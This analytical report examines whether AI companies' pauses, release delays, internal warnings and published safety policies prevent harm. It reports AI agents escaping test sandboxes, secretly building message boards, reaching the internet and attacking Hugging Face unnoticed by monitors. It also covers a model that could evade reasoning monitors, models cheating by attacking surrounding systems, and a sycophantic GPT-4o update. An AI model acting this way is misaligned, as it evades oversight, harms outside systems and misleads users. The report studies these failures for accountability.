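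A pause of that kind can still prevent the next incident, but OpenAI wrote that this one brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total. It did say that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running a model) that it monitors, so a job that needs 1,000 hours of computing to run its models needs about 200 more for monitoring. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing, but the company needs that extra computing every time it runs such a job, long after a two-week pause is over.

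The pause did not affect OpenAI's income. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The commercial risk was that rivals could train at full speed in the meantime. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI may have wanted investors to see it as responsible, though they might equally have worried that it was falling behind.

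The September pause came after a research model that was supposed to work offline got onto the internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped work on its most powerful models more widely. The company was again reacting to an incident, although its own systems had caught this one quickly.

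OpenAI's tests during those 11 days are the best evidence that a pause was needed. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses, along with mistakes in how it had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these faults before it resumed training.

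One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. People outside OpenAI can check that at least one of these dangers existed, which is rarely possible with a hold. But the flaw's existence doesn't show that a model in training would have found it in those 11 days.

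Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the summer measures on other grounds. Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly agreed and called for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. A two-week pause may be enough to fix a specific flaw in a sandbox, but it does very little to address the worry that models are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them.

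### The delay and restriction of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is different because a written rule, the Preparedness Framework, was in place before the decision. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI staff concluded from their tests and from expert assessments that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

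Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow development. This is some evidence that the finding changed the decision, because OpenAI had set out this reason for slowing development in December 2023, when it first published the framework. A company that gives safety as its reason only after delaying a model could have chosen that reason to suit the delay.

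The length of the delay is less certain. OpenAI put it at "several weeks", but when it announced the hold, it was unclear when Astra would otherwise have come out. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Some of the safety work would probably have been necessary anyway, so the true delay could be shorter.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is good, though most of it comes from OpenAI. The company asked the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to V8's maintainers, who can confirm them.

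OpenAI then changed the model as well as delaying it, and measured some of the changes. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, giving each model a very hard or impossible task that it could cheat on by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

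These results are hard to reconcile with those of the AI Security Institute, which found Astra more than four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unsanctioned attack. Both sets of tests ran without safeguards that could block the models, so missing safeguards don't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the models faced different temptations in the two sets of tests. OpenAI designed its traps around an incident it had just spent weeks studying, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning to avoid another. Models can also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which may affect some tests more than others.

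OpenAI released Astra, which behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but took one clear step backwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when researchers told it to. Any misconduct by Astra would therefore be harder to catch.

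OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It placed a more substantial limit on the model's most advanced hacking abilities, reserving them for a small group of testers and planning to widen access gradually to people defending computer systems.

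The restriction had drawbacks for OpenAI and its customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing their own weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. An ordinary product team would have little reason to restrict a finished product this way, since the people at risk were mostly potential targets of attacks who weren't paying OpenAI. The restriction is therefore better evidence than the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation that safety concerns can prevail over commercial ones, even though the model came out within a month.

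Publicity is a stronger rival explanation in this case. When OpenAI said that Astra might be the first model to reach its Critical level, it was also advertising how capable Astra was. At launch, OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's best and came meaningfully close to artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The August warning made that September claim more believable. But publicity would explain the announcement better than it would explain the restrictions, which annoyed paying customers after the news coverage had faded.

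Nobody in government seems to have ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. But OpenAI had reason to expect new rules, since the administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. An article reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Showing that it can limit itself voluntarily gives a company a better argument against legal restrictions.

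### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and restricted who could use it. The concern was the model's ability to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*. Both attackers and defenders can use such a model, but if defenders have it first, they can repair their software before attackers find the flaws.

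Anthropic appears to have restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had once committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, about two months before the restriction. The commitment can't have forced the decision, because it was no longer in effect and covered training rather than access. Another provision of the policy may have played a part, but there is no clear evidence of one.

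OpenAI's delay of Astra suggests that a written rule can make a company delay a release. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview suggests that its managers were willing to give up sales even though no such rule required it, which reflects well on the company's culture. But a voluntary restriction is a weaker guarantee than a rule, because managers who are free to hold one model back are equally free to release the next.

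In June, Anthropic released what Axios called a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. General customers waited about two months and got a more limited product. Anthropic would have lost some revenue while they waited, but a very large model can be expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might restrict access for that reason alone. The publicity explanation also applies, for much the same reasons as with Astra.

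Later tests support the view that models like Mythos Preview need care. By August, the AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the activity came from Mythos 5, a model in the same family as Mythos Preview. However, the tests covered how a related model behaves when left to act alone, while Anthropic's stated worry in April was about what people might do with Mythos Preview.

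Any benefit from the hold was temporary. By September OpenAI was selling a model with Critical hacking ability, even if it kept the most dangerous part from most customers. Anthropic gave people time to repair their software, and how much harm that prevented depends on how many did.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict Astra and Mythos because customers use those models on the companies' own systems. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't add a filter afterwards or cut off a user who misuses it. The developer has to do any safety work before release.

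In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of its first open-weight model in years. Sam Altman wrote that the company needed more time to run safety tests and especially to review "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he confirmed the launch had been set for the following week, which is unusually good evidence that a release was planned. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, called the model "phenomenal" but said of an open release, "This one can't be deprecated."

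However, Altman said that more tests were needed, not that staff had found anything wrong. The delay shows that OpenAI would postpone a launch to look for dangers, but not that it would cancel one after finding them. OpenAI released the model, under the name gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, less than four weeks later. Outsiders cannot tell from these events whether OpenAI delayed the launch for safety or because the model was not ready.

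In February 2019, OpenAI published the weights of only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing fears of misuse. It published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

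## When have internal warnings been missed or overruled?

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed a warning to top executives. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 29 September 2026). The employees said the company added no new protections.

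The first two of the four steps worked here, since two people noticed a danger and their warning reached executives with the authority to act on it. The third step failed because the executives decided to carry on. The headline's claim that OpenAI ignored the employees is slightly inaccurate, because they received an answer about the schedule. Their warning was overruled, which is arguably worse than if it had gone unread.

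Some of the work OpenAI rushed to meet its launch date was safety testing, which should have informed the launch.

The evidence for the exchange is fairly good. The New York Times saw the messages, although its account of what happened afterwards comes from employees who spoke anonymously. It doesn't give an exact date for the emails or name the executives who replied. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, didn't deny the exchange in his quoted statements. He said that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, and that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

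A dismissed warning can look more impressive after an accident than it did at the time. Suppose staff at a large company raise 200 safety concerns a year (the numbers are invented), managers set aside 40, and one of those 40 comes before an accident. Reporters will hear about that one and probably never about the other 39. So a dismissed warning is stronger evidence if it was specific and the accident happened in the way it predicted. This warning fits that description well. The employees complained about the monitoring of model tests, the attack came out of a model test, and OpenAI later admitted that important monitors weren't running on that test.

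Outsiders who brought OpenAI bad news described a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a nonprofit called the Objective-See Foundation reported a bug that could expose a user's private chat logs on a compromised device. The report sat unaddressed until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the bug. Both cases concern ordinary computer security, but they are some evidence about culture. OpenAI acted on both warnings, though it was slow to welcome them.

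### The signs before the attack

OpenAI had other chances to prevent the attack besides the emails. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its investigation, describes several. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports more from the technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

The attackers were AI agents, copies of a model that act on their own to complete a task. OpenAI was testing them on very hard hacking problems, some of which may have had no solution. All the agents were supposed to work offline, and many were supposed to work alone. Instead, agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system, which they also used to reach the internet.

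| When (2026) | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Poor monitoring of model tests | Executives kept to the schedule | The decision to act |
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know what the messages meant | The warning reaching someone with authority |
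| 27 June | An automated alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop | The decision to act |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents overloading the shared system until it failed | Staff closed one route, rebuilt the system and restarted the tests | Carrying out an effective fix |
| 8 to 13 July | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported | The tests continued | Detection |

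The late May sighting came about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI wrote that the existence of the message board and the significance of the messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. But Sabin reports that responders had traced the 27 June alert to the same board. If both accounts are right, two groups of employees had seen the board before July, and neither got the information to those leaders.

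This made the July repair much less useful. Those leaders had the authority to act and did so quickly. They removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. As far as they knew, they had fixed a technical fault. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

The attack went unnoticed because OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning in these tests, although it did so in many of its large training runs and for most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

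That estimate is the best available answer to the question of whether listening to the two employees would have helped. It probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because it describes the version running in August, after OpenAI had spent weeks studying this incident and improving its monitors' ability to spot the same behaviour. An alert also might not have led staff to stop the test. They had received one on 27 June, investigated it and let the test continue.

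OpenAI needed both a monitor on the tests and a rule about what to do when it went off, and has since added both. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such a rule had applied on 27 June, the on-call staff would have struggled to justify their decision, assuming the alert counted as severe. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Staff apparently lacked these in June, although the company's written procedure for *releasing* a model was quite detailed.

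The release procedure offered little protection because the model that led the attack was for internal research only and would never have come up for a release decision. OpenAI had also removed many of the usual safeguards to see what its models could do at full strength. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. Without them, preventing an attack depended almost entirely on the sandbox and whoever was watching it.

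Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that nobody at OpenAI knew its agents were responsible until about a week after the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

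Workload may explain part of the delay. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often ran several fast tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. One source also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, though Reuters couldn't establish a link to the attack. OpenAI said Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't respond when asked what they were.

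Independent investigators have confirmed much about the attack but very little about the warnings. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore starts after the emails, the May sighting and the June alert. For those, outsiders depend on OpenAI and on what its staff tell reporters. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a shorter summary published the same day.

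### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

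California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and falsely told the public that it tested models under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this figure is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these losses of control itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

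The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this matters more for this question than the number of incidents, because a company that discourages warnings will get fewer of them and may take their absence as a good sign. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three employees OpenAI had recently fired made a similar accusation in October, which OpenAI disputes.

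California claims that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state wants a judge to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is very little for a company of this size. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more.

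Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to OpenAI's detailed public reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

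No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November, and a complaint presents only one side's case. The lawsuit may still produce better evidence than anything public so far. The state has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and the two employees' emails would be obvious evidence to seek. A court could order OpenAI to hand over the dated emails and the executives' full replies. These might show either that the warning was as clear as the employees say or that the executives had a better answer than the one reported in the press.

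### Other companies' tests

As OpenAI points out, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their own models got out of test environments and entered outside systems. Their safety staff didn't prevent it. This weakens the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it also suggests that internal safeguards aren't enough, since those at several companies failed in much the same way within a few months.

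OpenAI has the largest known number of incidents in which models behaved in ways the company called "concerning", according to The New York Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic, told the paper that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI because of its very bad security and sloppy training, but added that the other companies were not much better. OpenAI has also searched its old records for unauthorised internet access and found cases it had missed, so a company that searched less thoroughly would have fewer known incidents.

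### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or much too eager to please. The model praised bad ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the review OpenAI published the following month, is unusually open about how the company decided to release the update.

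Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that could delay a launch measured it.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on these results rather than on their testers' vague unease, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

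Testers sensed a problem with the update but couldn't say exactly what was wrong. Their warning reached the people in charge, who made the wrong decision. This mistake is easier to sympathise with than the one before the Hugging Face attack, because a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off might never release anything.

The A/B test could hardly have detected the model's sycophancy. People often like being flattered, so a model that flatters them can be expected to do well on any test that measures whether they like it.

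The managers could have weighed the evidence as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of updates have the serious fault of flattering users. Because users enjoy flattery, 90% of flattering updates get a good A/B result, compared with 80% of sound ones. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 20% of sound ones. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 9. If the two signals are independent within each group of updates, the good A/B result multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the testers' unease multiplies them by 3. The odds are then about 3.4 to 9, a probability of about 27%.

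| Evidence so far | Probability that the update is dangerously flattering |
|---|---|
| Before any testing | 10% |
| After a good A/B result | 11% |
| After the testers' unease as well | 27% |

On these numbers, the A/B result slightly raises the probability of a fault, so it shouldn't have reassured anyone. The testers' vague comments are more useful evidence. A 27% chance of a fault might not justify cancelling the update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what the testers were reacting to.

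The training had a similar flaw because it relied partly on user approval, which OpenAI then also used to decide whether the training had worked. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Most users had the faulty version for three or four days. But OpenAI said then that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update still reached many people, some of them in distress, and nobody has a reliable count of how many it harmed.

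User complaints helped alert OpenAI to the problem, so the public did some of the testing. OpenAI could at least roll back the update, which it could not have done with an open-weight model.

After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was hard to quantify. It appears to have applied that rule when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. As in the earlier episode, the model had improved on something users value, but its behaviour worried testers. OpenAI hasn't said that the 2025 commitment led to the cancellation, but the decision is at least consistent with a company learning from a mistake.

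Two lawsuits accuse OpenAI of more than misjudging an update. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o the year before, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its own lawsuit that OpenAI and Sam Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. These allegations concern ChatGPT's wider history, and the review of the April update can't confirm them.

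### Two launches in 2023

Microsoft and Google both launched chatbots in 2023 after staff or test users had reported problems. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot for its Bing search engine in India, and some users complained that it was rude and erratic. Microsoft still launched it widely in February 2023, and within days had to limit the length of conversations because the chatbot was threatening people and declaring love to them. Kokotajlo later said that the early tests had gone ahead without the approval of a safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared. He was one of nine current and former OpenAI employees who accused OpenAI of recklessness and secrecy in a New York Times report in June 2024. At Google, Bloomberg reported in April 2023, employees who tried the Bard chatbot before its launch called it a "pathological liar" and begged the company not to release it. The head of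 Google's AI governance team also overruled her own staff's risk evaluation, which had found Bard unready, according to Bloomberg. She said she had passed the risks on to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In the next case, the people who should have objected to harmful content had approved it, so no warning was ignored. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for what the company's chatbots could write. Its examples of acceptable behaviour included "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

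Meta confirmed that the document was real. It said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them, but it did so only after Reuters asked about them. The internal reviewers get no credit for detection under the questions used earlier to judge a claimed prevention, because a journalist found the problem first. Meta later said it was also updating its policies to stop its chatbots from talking to teenagers about subjects such as self-harm and inappropriate romance.

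The first of the four steps failed in an unusual way. The reviewers approved a document that stated the problem in plain English, and nothing public suggests that any of them raised it as a danger. By contrast, a tester can miss a dangerous ability because it takes weeks of work to draw out of a model. Once the reviewers had approved the document, the later steps had no reported danger to act on, and any engineer who built the chatbot to match it would have been following the rules.

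Perhaps so many people approved the document because nobody read all 200-plus pages. Each department may have read the parts that concerned it and assumed that the others were checking the rest. If three reviewers each had an 80% chance of catching a bad passage and worked independently, at least one would catch it more than 99% of the time. If two of them relied on the third, the chance would fall to 80%, even though the document would still have three approvals.

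The reviewers may also have been answering a narrower question than the public would expect. The rules marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate and, according to Reuters, stated that they didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. A lawyer checking such a list for legal violations may approve an item that a child psychologist would immediately reject. Meta has never published a full account of how the approval happened, so both explanations are guesses. Either way, the number of people who signed off on the rules doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them.

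The reaction came from outside the company, when California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies on 25 August 2025 about sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* lists the recipients, including Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok.

### Grok's images of real people

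Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would alter photographs of real people to make them sexual. Users could request this by replying to a photograph, and the result appeared publicly under the original post. Most of the people pictured were women who hadn't agreed to it, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

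On 9 January, xAI limited image-making on X to paying customers, but this didn't protect people from images those customers made. Five days later, after governments in several countries had threatened or begun action, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters could still get such images from Grok in the following weeks. The fourth step therefore failed as well, because the safeguard the company announced didn't reliably work.

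It is harder to say what happened at the earlier steps. Outside reviewers say that xAI has no meaningful safety team. If so, the company may have had no internal warning to miss. But its managers had enough warning from outside. The attorneys general had written to them four months before, and in August 2025 The Verge had reported that Grok's video tool produced nude clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. CNN reported in January, citing a source familiar with xAI, that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. If that is right, the main failure was at the third step, because the people in charge knew enough to act and preferred not to.

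Unlike other large AI companies, xAI barely had a safety team, and its image tool caused a scandal by undressing people on request. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that safety teams prevent some harm, particularly the obvious kind. Almost any competent tester would have tried such a request and found the problem within an hour.

The comparison is confounded, though, mainly by leadership. A founder who dislikes restrictions is likely to hire few safety staff and also to order a permissive product. If that happened here, the small team and the harmful images have a common cause, and hiring 50 more testers might have changed little, because Musk could have overruled them.

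Grok was also part of a social network, so anyone with an account could find a stranger's photograph, alter it and publish the result in one place. People who make such images with a separate app have to post them elsewhere, and researchers can't easily count the ones that are never posted. The design of X therefore probably increased both the harm and its visibility. WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's tools to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Those companies had far more safety staff and still didn't prevent the abuse, though it apparently happened on a much smaller scale.

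Researchers could remove the differences in users and publicity by sending the same requests to every company's image tool, but the difference in leadership would remain. To separate the effect of leadership from that of staffing, they would need the rare company that greatly enlarged or cut its safety team while keeping the same leaders and much the same product.

The other cases are also evidence against a simple link between staffing and safety. OpenAI had many safety employees when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and two employees had warned about the weakness that let the attack go unnoticed. Meta had enough reviewers for three departments to sign one document. A company with almost no safety staff will probably miss dangers that a modest team would catch quickly, but more staff can't help much if managers won't delay a test when a safety employee asks.

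## Do published safety policies change what companies do?

The thresholds in a safety policy work as if-then promises. If tests show that a model has crossed one, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic built its first policy around such promises.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people create dangerous weapons would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which protect better against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it had trouble choosing safeguards for models several generations away.

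Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds a safety margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each dangerous level of ability. If a model stays below that threshold, Google assumes that no model the company builds before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level.

These policies depend on measuring what a model can do, and the results are often unclear. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model can pass those tests without being much use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

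The effect of a safety policy depends heavily on whether safeguards apply only after staff have shown that a model is dangerous, or apply until staff have shown that it is safe. Under the first approach, safeguards will often come too late, while under the second, the company will sometimes use safeguards it didn't need. Anthropic chose the second approach for ASL-3.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

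Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. The ASL-3 rules on misuse mainly concern people with modest resources and expertise who want to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet these rules, Anthropic developed better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers.

This is the best evidence that a published policy has changed what a company does. Much of it comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy and later joined Anthropic. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (tricks for getting forbidden help) on these subjects better than they would have without the policy or something very like it.

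His reasons are as much organizational as technical. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Before a classifier that worked in experiments could protect anyone, engineers had to build it into the systems that serve customers, make it cheap to run, and update those systems as the classifier changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Staff also had to check that other companies' platforms offering Anthropic's models ran the same filters.

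These six jobs were spread across departments with different managers and priorities, and some of the people involved had their own views about what was dangerous. If each job had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of getting done without a company-wide rule, the chance of all six getting done would be only 53%. One gap can be enough for an attacker, who can use the platform that has no filter.

The policy gave these people a shared written goal. It also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to meet regularly with many departments and to be involved in decisions that might weaken the filters. Karnofsky advised that officer, and teams brought him questions about what they had to do. He thinks that without the policy, only some people would have prioritized the work, and the models would have been easy to trick.

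Karnofsky has an interest in believing that a policy he helped design was a success, but he had also spent about a year pushing to loosen it, so he wasn't defending all of it. His account is specific enough to be credible, but it is still one insider's opinion about what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Nobody has published a dated plan from before the policy to check it against. Some other companies have since added similar biology filters. Anthropic counts this as a further success for its policy, but it could also mean that Anthropic would have added some kind of filter anyway.

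Karnofsky is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. On the five questions used earlier to judge claimed preventions, the filters do well on whether the company made a sacrifice, since they took a lot of work and annoyed some customers, but badly on whether later evidence showed the danger was real.

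The effect on security was more mixed. ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes such a large file harder to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that this focus took attention away from duller work, such as fixing many small weaknesses across the company. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against a skilled employee who already had access to the weights.

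### The case against OpenAI

The main collection of alleged broken promises comes from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies and criticises companies that don't follow them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's complaints against OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the group looks for violations, its list can't show how often companies keep their promises, but readers can check each complaint fairly well against the companies' own documents.

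In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule it out and took the cautious view, much as Anthropic had done with biology.

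Because of the High rating, OpenAI ran a monitor that first picked out conversations about cybersecurity and then judged whether they were dangerous. The company also required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 88.8% of the model's dangerous or high-risk answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were actually dangerous or high-risk.

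OpenAI also had to decide whether these safeguards were good enough. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal" jailbreaks and found six. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get past the monitor on every request in a set of six dangerous ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its testers found didn't justify stopping the launch, because it had other safeguards and would fix the weaknesses. That may have been right, but the process didn't require anyone outside the company to agree.

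The Midas Project's complaint was about a different set of safeguards, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. It alleged that the High rating required these too and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", meaning it could work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this.

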